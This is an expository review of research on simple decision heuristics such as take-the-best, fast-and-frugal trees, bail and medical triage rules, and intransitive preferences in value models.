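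Dividing people's attention can make them less likely to use take-the-best. In another experiment, Bröder and Schiffer had half of the participants count the nines in a stream of digits while they chose between shares. The cues were available on the screen, and take-the-best paid slightly better than weighing all of them. Only 26% of the participants who counted nines used take-the-best, compared with 60% of those who did not. Bröder and Newell infer that combining a few visible cues takes little effort, and that the hard part is working out which rule pays. But when participants had to recall facts about the suspects in an invented crime, a second task made take-the-best more common.

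The payoff affected the choice of rule in other experiments too. Bröder and Newell compared 11 conditions in which people were new to the task. The more take-the-best earned relative to the weighted-additive rule, the more people used it, with a correlation of 0.83 across the conditions. But in every condition, a sizeable minority used the rule that paid less. Bröder's group tested 15 aspects of personality that could plausibly explain who used which rule, but found none that did.

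Even in studies where every cue is visible, the share of people classed as using a non-compensatory rule varies widely, from 0% to 81% in Pachur's review. In one study, take-the-best described almost two-thirds of the airport customs officers better than a compensatory rule did. Pachur noticed that studies with high shares tended to show people many cues and to use a different pair of symbols or words for each cue. He varied both features in two experiments, in which people saw two diamonds described by four or eight cues, along with the importance of each cue, and chose the more valuable diamond. The table shows how many people he classed as users of take-the-best.

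| | Four cues | Eight cues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment | 5 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Second experiment | 1 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

Take-the-best was more common with eight cues than with four in both experiments, and the symbols made no clear difference. Pachur's explanation is that people can take in up to about four objects at a glance but have to count larger numbers. With eight cues, people who still combined them took much longer, and their typical error rate was higher than with four cues, rising from 8% to 19% in the first experiment and from 8% to 29% in the second.

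With eight cues, 18 of 40 people switched to take-the-best in the first experiment, but only 8 of 80 did in the second. Participants in the second experiment had more training and could take breaks, which may have made it easier to combine the cues. Some of the drop could also come from the choice of diamond pairs. In the first experiment, take-the-best predicted a different choice from both tallying and the weighted-additive rule on every eight-cue pair. For the second, Pachur chose pairs that would also distinguish tallying from the weighted-additive rule, so take-the-best and the weighted-additive rule predicted different choices on only 18 of 120 pairs.

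### Learning which rule pays

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, studied how people come to prefer one rule over another. Participants repeatedly chose between investments described by several cues and received feedback. Take-the-best worked better in one environment, while combining the cues worked better in another. Participants moved towards the rule that worked better in their environment.

Rieskamp and Otto explain the change by reinforcement. In their theory, each person has a numerical expectancy for each rule, which starts from the person's initial preference and grows by the payoff each time the person earns something by using the rule. The probability of using a rule is its expectancy divided by the sum of all the expectancies. If the expectancy is 30 for the weighted-additive rule and 10 for take-the-best, the chance of using take-the-best is 25%. If the person then earns 10 by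 using take-the-best, its expectancy rises to 20 and the chance of using it again rises to 20/50, or 40%.

The theory also implies that habits are hard to change. With expectancies of 300 and 100, the chance is again 25%, but the same payoff of 10 raises it to only about 27%. Bröder and Schiffer found such habits in an experiment, reported in 2006, in which they reversed the payoffs after 80 trials. Most participants kept the rule that had worked before, even after a hint that something had changed. People who combined cues were somewhat more likely to persist than people who used take-the-best.

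Switching of this kind makes people harder to classify, because someone who used take-the-best for 60 trials and the weighted-additive rule for the next 60 could look like an error-prone user of either one. Lee and Gluck (2021), in *Modeling Strategy Switches in Multi-attribute Decision Making*, developed a statistical method that estimates when a person changed rules. It assigns substantial prior probability to no change, so that a few odd choices do not count as a switch. It also estimates how prone each person and the group as a whole are to switching. Pachur analysed his 120 trials in phases and found that the mix of rules stayed fairly stable, as one might expect in a task without feedback.

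### One process with an adjustable setting

In the experiments so far, researchers assumed that people select one rule from a "toolbox" of separate rules. Some psychologists think a single process with an adjustable setting could produce the same variety of behavior.

The setting might be how much evidence a person wants before deciding. In *Evidence accumulation in decision making*, Lee and Cummins (2004) describe a process that examines cues one at a time and keeps a running total. Two versions of this process are take-the-best, which stops as soon as there is any evidence for one option, and what they call the rational model, which stops only after examining all the cues.

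For example, a cue with validity v can count as evidence of strength ln(v / (1 − v)). The four cues in the earlier example then have strengths of 1.39, 0.85, 0.62 and 0.20. On items of the third type, the first cue favours A and the other three favour B. A person who stops as soon as there is any evidence looks at one cue and chooses A. A person who stops only when the total reaches at least 2 in either direction looks at all four cues. The total in favour of A starts at 1.39 and falls to 0.54, −0.08 and finally −0.28, so this person chooses B. On items of the first type, the same person reaches 2.23 after two cues and stops.

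This would explain some of the behaviour that Newell and Shanks observed. Several participants bought a needless cue on 30% to 50% of trials, which is too often for take-the-best and too seldom for someone who always buys every cue. Under a toolbox theory, they must have mixed rules or made many mistakes, but a person with an intermediate threshold would stop early on some trials and continue on others. Hausmann and Läge (2008), in *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making*, similarly attribute the amount of information people acquire to how confident each person wants to be. Newell has compared such a process to an adjustable spanner. Bröder and Newell report that a threshold model did better than separate rules in one comparison, even after a penalty for its greater complexity.

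A researcher could instead let the weights differ from person to person. Steeply falling weights can imitate take-the-best, so one formula can then fit both kinds of chooser. Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch proposed a network model that works roughly this way. Each cue and each option is a node. A cue that favours an option raises the activation of that option's node, and a cue against the option lowers it. Activation also flows back from the options to the cues, so the cues that support the leading option gain influence. The process repeats until the network settles, and the model then chooses the option with the higher activation.

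In this network, the initial weight of a cue is (v − 0.5)^P, where P differs from person to person. With P = 1, the four cues have weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and the last three together outweigh the first. With P = 2, the weights are 0.09, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.0025, and the first outweighs the other three combined. Changing P alone can therefore make a compensatory chooser look non-compensatory.

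### Response times and changing evaluations

Because these accounts can predict the same choices, researchers have also looked at how long people take to choose. If people use take-the-best, they should take longer when the first cue that differs between the options is further down the list. If they read all the cues and add them up, the time should depend mainly on the number of cues. If they use the network process, conflicting cues should slow them down, and an extra cue that agrees with the rest could speed them up.

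Bröder and Gaissmaier (2007), in *Sequential processing of cues in memory-based multiattribute decisions*, reanalysed response times from experiments in which people recalled the cues from memory. People whose choices fitted take-the-best took longer to decide when they would have had to retrieve more cues to find one that differed between the options. The number of cues explained their response times better than the similarity of the options or the difficulty of the decision did. This is good evidence that they searched one cue at a time, because a process that combined all the cues at once could produce the same choices but would not by itself produce this pattern of response times. Some participants in one experiment seemed to use an even simpler rule, which Bröder and Gaissmaier call "take the first". They retrieved cues in order of how easily they came to mind and stopped at the first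 that differed between the options.

Bergert and Nosofsky found similar evidence in 2007 using visible cues. Their participants learned from feedback which of two pictured insects was more poisonous, and then judged new insects. Bergert and Nosofsky let the weights in the weighted-additive model differ for each person, which made the model hard to tell apart from take-the-best by choices alone. Response times favoured take-the-best for most people.

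Pachur's diamond study supports the same conclusion for people who used take-the-best. In his first experiment, these people took about as long with eight cues as with four, although only five of them were in the four-cue conditions. People who combined cues took more than three times as long with eight cues as with four. Pachur concludes that people may combine four cues at a glance but need slow, deliberate work for eight. This is a problem for any theory in which people combine cues automatically however many there are.

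Forst and Glöckner (2026) provide the most recent evidence for a single process in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*. They showed 128 people 60 pairs of shares, with predictions from four experts and each expert's past accuracy. They told half of the participants to decide quickly and intuitively, and the other half to take their time and reflect. Participants rated their confidence after each choice.

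On average, take-the-best matched 87% of people's choices, tallying 81%, the weighted-additive rule 89%, and the network with settings fitted to each person 93%. Because all these rates were high, Forst and Glöckner classified people by their choices, response times and confidence together. The network best described 59% of people, the weighted-additive rule 28%, take-the-best 10% and tallying 3%. People who reflected took about nine seconds per choice instead of under six, but the mix of rules did not change significantly. When Forst and Glöckner tested the models on choices they had not used for fitting, the network's share rose to about 70%, so its extra flexibility does not explain its success.

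Much of the evidence distinguishing the network from the weighted-additive rule came from response times. People were slower when the experts disagreed and neither share was clearly better, as the network predicts. Forst and Glöckner's version of the weighted-additive rule predicts the same time for every pair, because there are always four experts. But someone who weighed every cue and hesitated over close sums would also be slower on those pairs. Confidence ratings did not favour the network, whose predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings, against 0.35 for the rule.

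Another test is whether people change their minds about the cues while they decide. A person who applies a heuristic treats a cue's validity as fixed, but the network strengthens the cues that agree with the winning option. Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler (2009), in *Coherence Shifts in Probabilistic Inference Tasks*, found that people's ratings of cue validity shifted this way. Pachur also cites several studies in which people classed as users of take-the-best were slower or less confident when later cues contradicted the deciding one. If they had stopped at the deciding cue, they would not have known about the contradiction.

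Supporters of the toolbox reply that many of these experiments put all the cues on the screen. Gigerenzer and Todd argued in 1999 that tasks without search are unsuitable for testing rules that consist largely of limits on search. Forst and Glöckner's experiment used four free and visible cues, and a toolbox theory would also predict roughly the low share of take-the-best users they found. Their result provides little evidence about people who have to pay for cues or recall them.

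Bröder and Newell, who come from different sides of this dispute, concluded in 2008 that the data could not settle it, because a switch between rules and a change of threshold can look the same. They added that both theories are incomplete without an account of how people choose the rule or set the threshold. Making that choice seemed to be the most demanding part of the task in their experiments. When the cues were visible, people given a second task could still combine information but were less able to discover that they could ignore it.

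## Bail decisions in London courts: threshold rules in professional practice

English magistrates have to decide for themselves which facts matter, whereas people in most laboratory experiments choose from a short list of cues and often know how reliable each one is. When magistrates adjourn a criminal case, they can release the defendant on unconditional bail, on bail with conditions such as a curfew, or not at all, in which case the defendant stays in custody until the next hearing. They usually hear only a few minutes of argument before deciding. Gibbs (2022), in *Is imprisonment before trial the result of poor risk assessment?*, cites a study in which prosecutors took three and a half minutes on average to argue for custody, and defence lawyers took five and a half.

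### The matching heuristic

Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, tested whether a simple rule or a weighted sum better predicted bail decisions in two London courts. The data came from 342 hearings before 116 magistrates. The magistrates could have used 25 cues, including facts about the case and earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and other courts. Dhami classed unconditional bail as non-punitive, and both conditional bail and custody as punitive.

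The simple rule was the matching heuristic, a relative of take-the-best that judges one case at a time instead of comparing two. Each cue has a critical value, which counts as a reason for a punitive decision:

1. Search: check the cues in a fixed order.
2. Stopping: stop at the first cue that has its critical value, or when a set number of cues have been checked.
3. Decision: if a cue had its critical value, decide punitively. Otherwise, grant unconditional bail.

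The researcher fits the rule to a sample of past decisions. A cue's critical value is the one that appears in more of the punitive decisions. The researcher ranks the cues by how often defendants with the critical value received a punitive decision, then tries every possible limit on the number of cues and keeps the one that reproduces the most decisions.

For one of the courts, this produced three questions, which Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2011), in *A Signal-Detection Analysis of Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, show as a diagram:

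1. Did the prosecution oppose bail or ask for conditions? If yes, decide punitively. If no, go on.
2. Did a previous court impose conditions or keep the defendant in custody? If yes, decide punitively. If no, go on.
3. Did the police impose conditions or keep the defendant in custody? If yes, decide punitively. If no, grant unconditional bail.

Suppose a defendant appears in court for the first time and the prosecution does not oppose bail, but the police had imposed a curfew. The first two answers are no and the third is yes, so the rule predicts a punitive decision. The rule does not directly use the offence or the defendant's record. The rule for the other court differed in only one cue.

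The weighted model predicted a punitive decision if a weighted sum of all 25 cues reached a threshold. In both courts, the matching heuristic fitted the decisions better than this model and also did better in cross-validation, where the models predicted decisions that had not been used to build them.

### Fast-and-frugal trees

The three questions form a fast-and-frugal tree, a decision tree in which every question has at least one exit, meaning an answer that leads directly to a decision. The last question has two exits, so a tree with m questions has m + 1. Luan and colleagues' first example is a procedure that New York paramedics used to sort the injured on 11 September 2001. Its first question is whether the person can walk, and anyone who can has to wait for treatment. It has five questions and six exits, whereas a tree with a separate exit for every combination of answers would have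 32.

In *FFTrees*, Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017) list four tasks in building a fast-and-frugal tree from data: choose the cues, set a threshold for each, put them in order, and decide which answer to each cue leads to an exit. One simple method splits each numerical cue at its median, then calculates how often a "yes" correctly indicates a condition such as heart disease and how often a "no" correctly indicates its absence. The more reliable answer becomes the exit, and the cues with the most reliable exits come first. The FFTrees software tries several thresholds per cue. By default, it then keeps the best four cues, builds trees with all eight possible arrangements of exits, and picks the one that best balances misses and false alarms for the user's purpose.

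These errors are misses, such as sending someone with a heart attack to an ordinary bed, and false alarms, such as sending someone without one to coronary care. Suppose three tests are each positive for 80% of patients with a heart attack and 20% of patients without one, and err independently. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients of each kind if the order of the tests stays the same and only the exits change.

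| Exit at first test | Exit at second test | Who goes to coronary care | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive: coronary care | Positive: coronary care | Anyone with a positive test | 8 | 488 |
| Positive: coronary care | Negative: ordinary bed | First test positive, or both others | 72 | 232 |
| Negative: ordinary bed | Positive: coronary care | First test positive and at least one other | 232 | 72 |
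| Negative: ordinary bed | Negative: ordinary bed | All three tests positive | 488 | 8 |

The tree in the first row misses only the patients for whom all three tests fail, which is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 8 patients. The two trees with mixed exits make the fewest total errors, but a hospital that considers misses much worse than false alarms might still prefer the first tree.

Luan and colleagues prove that the misses and false alarms always change in these directions, whatever the cues are like. When two trees have the same cues in the same order, the tree that exits to coronary care at the first question where their exits differ will send at least as many patients to coronary care as the other, even if all its later exits lead to an ordinary bed.

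The London tree has the same form as the first row, because a single "yes" is enough for a punitive decision. This would make sense for a court that considers a mistaken release much worse than an unnecessary condition. But nobody can count the court's false alarms, because we can't observe what a defendant in custody would have done if released.

### The coronary care unit

A hospital can at least find out which patients had heart attacks. In the mid-1980s, family doctors at a 100-bed rural hospital in the United States sent 97 of 108 patients with suspected heart trouble to the coronary care unit, although only 24 had had a heart attack. In *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, Green and Mehr (1997) wanted to reduce these admissions with a formula that calculated the probability of acute heart disease from seven yes-or-no findings.

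Green described the formula to the department's doctors in November 1987. In alternate weeks from July 1988, the junior doctors who made the decisions carried cards with the probabilities on them. They sent 57% of patients to coronary care with the cards and 53% without, so the cards made no apparent difference. But the rate had fallen from 90% to 56% in the first half of 1988, before anyone had a card. The doctors were now about as good as the formula at telling which patients were having heart attacks.

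To show how the doctors could have managed this without calculating probabilities, Green and Mehr tried two simple rules on the data. One was a tally that sent a patient to coronary care if more than two of the seven findings were present. The other was a tree:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, a part of the heartbeat trace? If yes, send the patient to coronary care. If no, go on.
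2. Is chest pain the patient's main complaint? If no, choose an ordinary bed. If yes, go on.
3. Is any other finding on the list present? If yes, send the patient to coronary care. If no, choose an ordinary bed.

Both rules performed about as well as the formula. Luan and colleagues later wrote that the tree was more accurate than the formula, but the original article does not report this. The trial year included only 15 patients with heart attacks, too few to show a small difference between methods. The simple rules also depended on earlier statistical work, because the formula's developers had selected the seven findings from 57 candidates.

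Green and Mehr did not show that the doctors used either rule. In interviews, the doctors could remember the findings but not the probabilities, which suggests that they had learned what to look for. But they may have combined the findings in some other way. Hagen's (1997) editorial on the study, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, also credited the informal feedback the doctors received over several months.

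### The hiatus rule

Some managers use an even simpler rule, called the hiatus rule, to decide which customers are still active. They class a customer as inactive if the customer has bought nothing for a fixed period, such as nine months. The rule applies a threshold to the value of a single cue.

In 2008, Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim compared the hiatus rule with statistical models, including the Pareto/NBD model. This model uses the number and timing of a customer's purchases to estimate how often they buy and whether they have stopped. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier report that the hiatus rule correctly classified 83% of a clothing retailer's customers, compared with 75% for the Pareto/NBD model. For an airline the figures were 77% and 74%, and for an online CD shop both scored 77%. The statistical models were better at predicting total purchases across all customers.

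The two methods can disagree about a customer who used to buy every week but has bought nothing for six months. A nine-month rule still counts this customer as active, while the model estimates that such a frequent buyer has very likely left. The rule's success suggests that such differences mattered less than one might expect in these businesses. *Instant Customer Base Analysis* (2017), a conference presentation, suggests that the standard model may do no better than managers' rules because it leaves out direct marketing and regular buying patterns. Both methods could misclassify someone who shops only once a year, before Christmas.

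The hiatus rule's scores show how often it was right about customers, whereas the London results only show how well a rule predicted the magistrates' decisions.

### Was the comparison fair?

The matching heuristic had an advantage in London because Dhami's procedure adjusted how many cues the heuristic used, while the weighted model had to use all 25. Arndt Bröder pointed out that this gave the heuristic an extra adjustable setting.

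Dhami's cue weights were also a problem. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, explain that Dhami weighted each cue by the share of defendants with its critical value who received a punitive decision. Suppose 50% of defendants with the critical value of cue A receive a punitive decision, compared with 30% of the others, and that for cue B the shares are 75% and 70%. Cue A separates the defendants much better, but its weight is 0.50 and cue B's is 0.75. Weighting each cue by the difference between its two shares would give cue A 0.20 and cue B 0.05.

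Leiser and Schatzberg made a fairer comparison of the models, using 639 cases from two judges in an Israeli traffic court. They combined fines, licence suspensions and prison terms into one score and tested how well the models predicted whether a sentence was above or below the median. They tried both ways of setting the weights, and tested one version of the weighted model without fixing the number of cues in advance.

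Leiser and Schatzberg also changed how the heuristic finds its critical values, using proportions instead of counts. If 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women received severe sentences, Dhami's method would make "man" the critical value, because more men than women were punished severely. Using proportions would make it "woman". They found that the heuristic's average accuracy on cases not used for fitting was 61% with proportions and 57% with Dhami's method.

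With these improvements, the weighted model was slightly more accurate than the heuristic, but the difference was not statistically significant. The weighted model was clearly more accurate when it had the better weights but the heuristic kept Dhami's critical values. Letting the number of cues in the weighted model vary did not make it more accurate, so Bröder's objection, although reasonable, made little difference in these data.

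The heuristic used fewer than two cues on average, compared with six to nine for the weighted model when its number of cues was not fixed. But neither model predicted the sentences well, given that guessing would be right half the time. This may be partly because the sentence score gave equal weight to fines, suspensions and prison, as the researchers could not find out how the judges weighed them against each other. Luan and colleagues cite more favourable results for simple trees elsewhere, including decisions about whether to prescribe medication for depression.

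### Different rules, same decisions

The order of the three questions in the London tree does not affect its decisions, because any "yes" leads to a punitive decision and three "no" answers lead to unconditional bail. A magistrate who stopped after a "yes" to the question about the prosecution's request would therefore make the same decision as one who read all three answers first. So would a magistrate who gave each "yes" one point and decided punitively whenever the total was one or more.

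That last rule is a weighted sum, so a weighted model can reproduce the London tree perfectly, just as one can reproduce take-the-best. *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon, 2017) extends the point to fast-and-frugal trees in general. Dhami's results are good evidence against one weighted model of the magistrates, but they don't show whether the magistrates checked a few cues in order or combined them.

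The courtroom cues are also likely to be correlated. A prosecutor who knows that the police imposed a curfew may ask the court to continue it, and an earlier court may already have continued it. If all three usually agree, a magistrate who follows the prosecution will make nearly the same decisions as one who follows the police. A magistrate who ignored both could also make similar decisions by responding to the same facts about the case.

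Dhami found that the earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. This is evidence against the last explanation, but it doesn't rule it out, because the police and the magistrates could both have reacted to something that an observer in the courtroom did not record.

Unlike a laboratory researcher, an observer can't change the prosecution's request while keeping the rest of a hearing the same, or add hearings in which the cues disagree.

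Hypothetical cases allow the same control with magistrates. In work related to Dhami's (2001) doctoral thesis, *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, more than 80 magistrates decided 27 hypothetical cases. They also received seven of the cases a second time with only the defendant's name changed. According to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, only about a third of the magistrates were consistent, although they were very confident in their decisions. If a magistrate gives two different answers to the same case, a rule that uses only the facts of the case must predict one of them incorrectly. Hypothetical cases have a weakness that courtroom observation does not, because the magistrates know that no real defendant will be affected.

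Magistrates tend to say that they carefully balance a large amount of information when making bail decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that needs only three questions. They may not know how they decide, or may describe how they think they ought to decide. But they could also be right that they consider all the information, if most of it rarely changes the outcome. Leiser and Schatzberg hoped to compare their models with the traffic judges' accounts, but both judges declined to discuss the matter.

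### Passing the buck

Dhami described the London magistrates as "passing the buck" to the police, the prosecution and previous courts. A bail hearing is supposed to give the defendant an independent decision. If magistrates repeat an earlier restriction, a mistake by the police can go uncorrected at every later hearing, and each court that repeats the restriction gives the next one another reason to do the same.

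Where the law favours bail, a court that follows the prosecution cue and grants bail unconditionally when nobody objects is doing what it should. But when the prosecution does object, the court should inquire further, and under the rule it stops there. The pattern may also differ between courts. *An observational study of bail decision-making*, which covered 648 defendants' first appearances in Perth, Western Australia, found that legal factors contributed significantly to the decisions and that factors outside the law did not.

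The traffic court data raise a different concern about fairness. One of the two judges gave above-median sentences to 89% of absent Arab defendants, compared with 49% of absent Jewish defendants and about 45% of those who attended in both groups. These are raw percentages, so differences between the offences could explain some of the gap. For this judge, the combination of being Arab and being absent was the best single predictor of a severe sentence. Adding such combinations to the cues made the matching heuristic slightly more accurate.

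## Three patients and one score: which rules a value model can represent

A weighted sum can make the same decisions as the London bail tree, but not the same decisions as some other simple rules. A few rules can't be written as a score of any kind, however large the neural network that computes it. Small invented examples can show which rules these are, but not whether people use them, which psychologists have argued about since 1969.

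### Yes-or-no cues

A linear value model can match take-the-best if its weights fall steeply enough, and tallying if its weights are equal. With four yes-or-no cues, each option can be written as a string of digits in order of cue importance, so 1000 is an option with only the first cue in its favour. Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 then give each option a score equal to its string read as a binary number, and take-the-best always picks the option with the higher score.

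Such a model is less able to represent how often people make mistakes. With these weights, the Bradley-Terry formula gives 1000 a 73% chance against 0111, because their scores differ by only 1 (8 against 7). It gives 1111 a nearly 100% chance against 0000, because their scores differ by 15. But someone who uses take-the-best decides both pairs on the first cue, so if they make a mistake in one choice out of ten, both figures should be 90%. Multiplying all the weights by 2.2 raises the first figure to 90% but leaves the second near 100%.

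A neural value model has the same problem, because odds multiply in the Bradley-Terry model. If 1000 beats 0100 with odds of 9 to 1, and 0100 beats 0010 with odds of 9 to 1, then 1000 must beat 0010 with odds of 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%. But a constant rate of slips requires odds of 9 to 1 for all three pairs.

A researcher can fix this by adding a fixed chance that the person guesses. With very large weights and a 20% chance of guessing, the model predicts a 90% chance of choosing the higher-scoring option when the scores differ and a 50% chance of choosing either option when they tie. Pachur found that a constant error rate described his participants better than one that depended on the sums.

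### A threshold on one cue

Someone who applies an "any dependents" threshold gives patients with 0, 1 and 2 dependents 0, 1 and 1 points, respectively. No weight on the number of dependents in a linear model can reproduce those scores.

The table shows the result of fitting a linear model to equal amounts of data on the first three pairs, when this person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the correct points. The patients are alike in every other way. The best-fitting weight is about 0.49 per dependent.

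| Dependents | Person chooses the patient with more | Linear model predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 against 0 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 against 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 against 1 | 50% | 62% |
| 5 against 1 | 50% | 88% |

The linear model underestimates the effect of the first dependent and assigns an effect to the second, which has none. The error is 12 percentage points for two dependents against one. It grows to 38 for five against one, a pair outside the data, because the model adds 0.49 to the score for each extra dependent.

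An additive model solves the problem by letting each cue contribute to the score along a curve of any shape. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, points out that ordinary multiple regression is the special case in which all the curves are straight lines. In a neural value model, two hidden units are enough, since for d dependents the formula

max(d, 0) − max(d − 1, 0)

gives 0, 1, 1 and so on. But if the training data stop at two dependents, nothing in them forces the network to stay flat up to five.

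### Choices that go in a circle

The next example has three patients, each rated from 1 to 3 on three cues, where higher is better.

| Patient | First cue | Second cue | Third cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Someone who counts the cues in favour of each patient prefers A to B, because A is ahead on the first two cues, and B to C, because B is ahead on the first and third. But they also prefer C to A, because C is ahead on the second and third. These choices are intransitive, meaning they form a cycle. Tallying can't produce such a cycle with yes-or-no cues. The cycle is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, with cues in place of voters.

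A difference threshold can produce a cycle with only two cues. Suppose the chooser picks the patient who would gain more years of life, but goes by waiting time if the gap is less than three years. Patient D would gain 10 years and has waited 5, patient E would gain 12 and has waited 3, and patient F would gain 14 and has waited 1. D beats E on waiting time, because their gap in added life is only two years, and E beats F for the same reason. But F beats D, because their gap is four years.

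To fit these choices, a value model would have to score D above E, E above F, and F above D, which no three numbers can do. A larger network or more data won't help, because the problem applies, as Tversky observed, to any model that gives each option its own number, whatever the formula.

Suppose a researcher has equal numbers of choices for the three pairs of A, B and C, and the person always follows the tally. The differences s(A) − s(B), s(B) − s(C) and s(C) − s(A) add up to zero, so raising one means lowering another. In the Bradley-Terry model, lowering a difference below zero worsens the fit more than raising another above zero by the same amount improves it. The best fit therefore sets all three differences to zero and predicts 50% for each pair, even though the person chooses the same way every time.

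A pairwise model can fit the cycle because it doesn't need separate scores. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses a function v(x, y) that is positive when the person prefers x to y, with v(x, y) = −v(y, x) so the order of presentation makes no difference. A value model is the special case in which v(x, y) = s(x) − s(y). For patients D, E and F, v could be the first patient's waiting time minus the second's, plus 100 if the first would gain at least three more years of life than the second, or minus 100 if the second would gain at least three more than the first. This gives +2 for D over E, +2 for E over F, and 4 − 100 = −96 for D over F. The kidney model of Cousins and colleagues also compares patients cue by cue before combining the results, and some preference models for AI language models take two answers together as input.

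An unrestricted pairwise model requires more data than a value model. With five options, it has to estimate ten separate probabilities, while a value model has to estimate only four differences between scores.

People can also cycle without ignoring any information. Suppose someone squares the gap in added life, so that large gaps count disproportionately, and multiplies the gap in waiting time by three. D then beats E by 6 points to 4, and E beats F by 6 to 4, but F beats D by 16 to 12. Tversky called such rules additive difference models. He proved that with three or more cues, they rule out cycles only if each cue's contribution is proportional to its gap. With two cues, the contributions can instead follow a curve, provided it is the same curve for both apart from a change of units.

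A value model can fit preferences badly even when they contain no cycle. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, split preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the cyclic part adds 1 to the advantage of A over B, of B over C, and of C over A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A then beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 88% of the time, and A beats C 73% of the time. These preferences are transitive, but a value model that matched the first two figures would predict 98% for the third. With these scores, a cycle would appear only if the cyclic part added more than 2.

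### One reason with continuous cues

Take-the-best has no cycles, and with yes-or-no cues a single score can represent it. If two cues each had ten levels, weights of 10 and 1 would be enough. Finer measurement requires a larger ratio between the weights, and if both cues are continuous, no ratio is large enough. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1954 that a strict ordering of this kind cannot be represented by any real-valued score.

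The proof takes a few steps:

1. Suppose that added life comes first and waiting time second. For every possible amount of added life x, imagine two patients who would both gain x, one of whom has waited one year and the other two.
2. The patient who has waited longer must score higher, so the two scores mark the ends of an interval.
3. Both patients with a larger x must score above both patients with a smaller x, so the intervals for different values of x never overlap.
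4. Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers, and no two intervals share one.
5. The rational numbers can all be arranged in a list, but the possible values of x can't. There are too many intervals for each to have a rational number of its own, so the score can't exist.

This matters little for models fitted to data. Tversky notes that a score can represent any transitive preference if the options are finite in number or can be arranged in a list. Any real dataset is finite, and its measurements are rounded. For example, if added life is measured in whole months and nobody has waited 10,000 days, a score of 10,000 × months + days reproduces the rule exactly.

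A neural value model will make some mistakes when the gap in added life is tiny, because ordinary networks compute continuous functions. If it correctly scores the patient who has waited longer higher when added life is equal, it will still do so when the other patient would gain one second more. Few people would want to follow the strict rule in that case. But someone who treats such small gaps as ties is using a difference threshold, and their choices can then cycle.

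### Tversky's experiments

Tversky designed his experiments to catch people using a difference threshold. He used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Someone who ignored these differences would choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, but might prefer the better chance when comparing a with e.

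Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and Tversky invited back the eight who seemed to choose this way. Each chose from all ten pairs 20 times over five weeks. One of them preferred a to b 75% of the time, b to c 85%, c to d 80% and d to e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time.

To allow for inconsistent answers, Tversky tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a person who chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time should also choose x over z at least half the time. Six of the eight participants violated it, five of them to a statistically significant degree by his test. Afterwards, the participants were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

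The spacing of the gambles affected the results. Among 36 other students, 13 showed the expected pattern in a short test with these gambles. Only six did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he made the steps in the prize smaller.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and built sets of applicants based on the size of gap that each student seemed to ignore. Of the possible groups of three applicants, 31% produced cycles. He estimated that transitive preferences with random variation would have produced cycles in 20% of the groups, and a difference threshold in 30%. One student blamed a mistake for the cycles, but when Tversky explained the threshold rule, the student called the rule a reasonable way to choose.

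These experiments show that cycles can occur under favourable conditions, but not how common they are, because Tversky selected both the people and the options to produce cycles.

### The dispute over noise

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), argue that even the evidence for these few people is weak. They describe a student who meets an adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. The adviser picks the alumni centre over the library in two-thirds of cases, the library over the coffee shop in two-thirds, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre in two-thirds. She always picks the place closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day, so her preferences are transitive on any given day even though her combined choices look cyclic.

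Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether some mixture of transitive rankings could explain a person's choices. Any such mixture must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

for every three options. The adviser's choices just satisfy it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% and x over z 70% would violate it, with a total of 1.1, although these majorities don't form a cycle.

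Only one of Tversky's eight participants violated this condition significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the gambling experiment with 18 unscreened people and added two new sets of gambles. One person violated the condition significantly, in two of the three sets. In simulations of other possible patterns of choice, their test detected about 77% of violations, so it would probably have found cycles if they had been common and strong.

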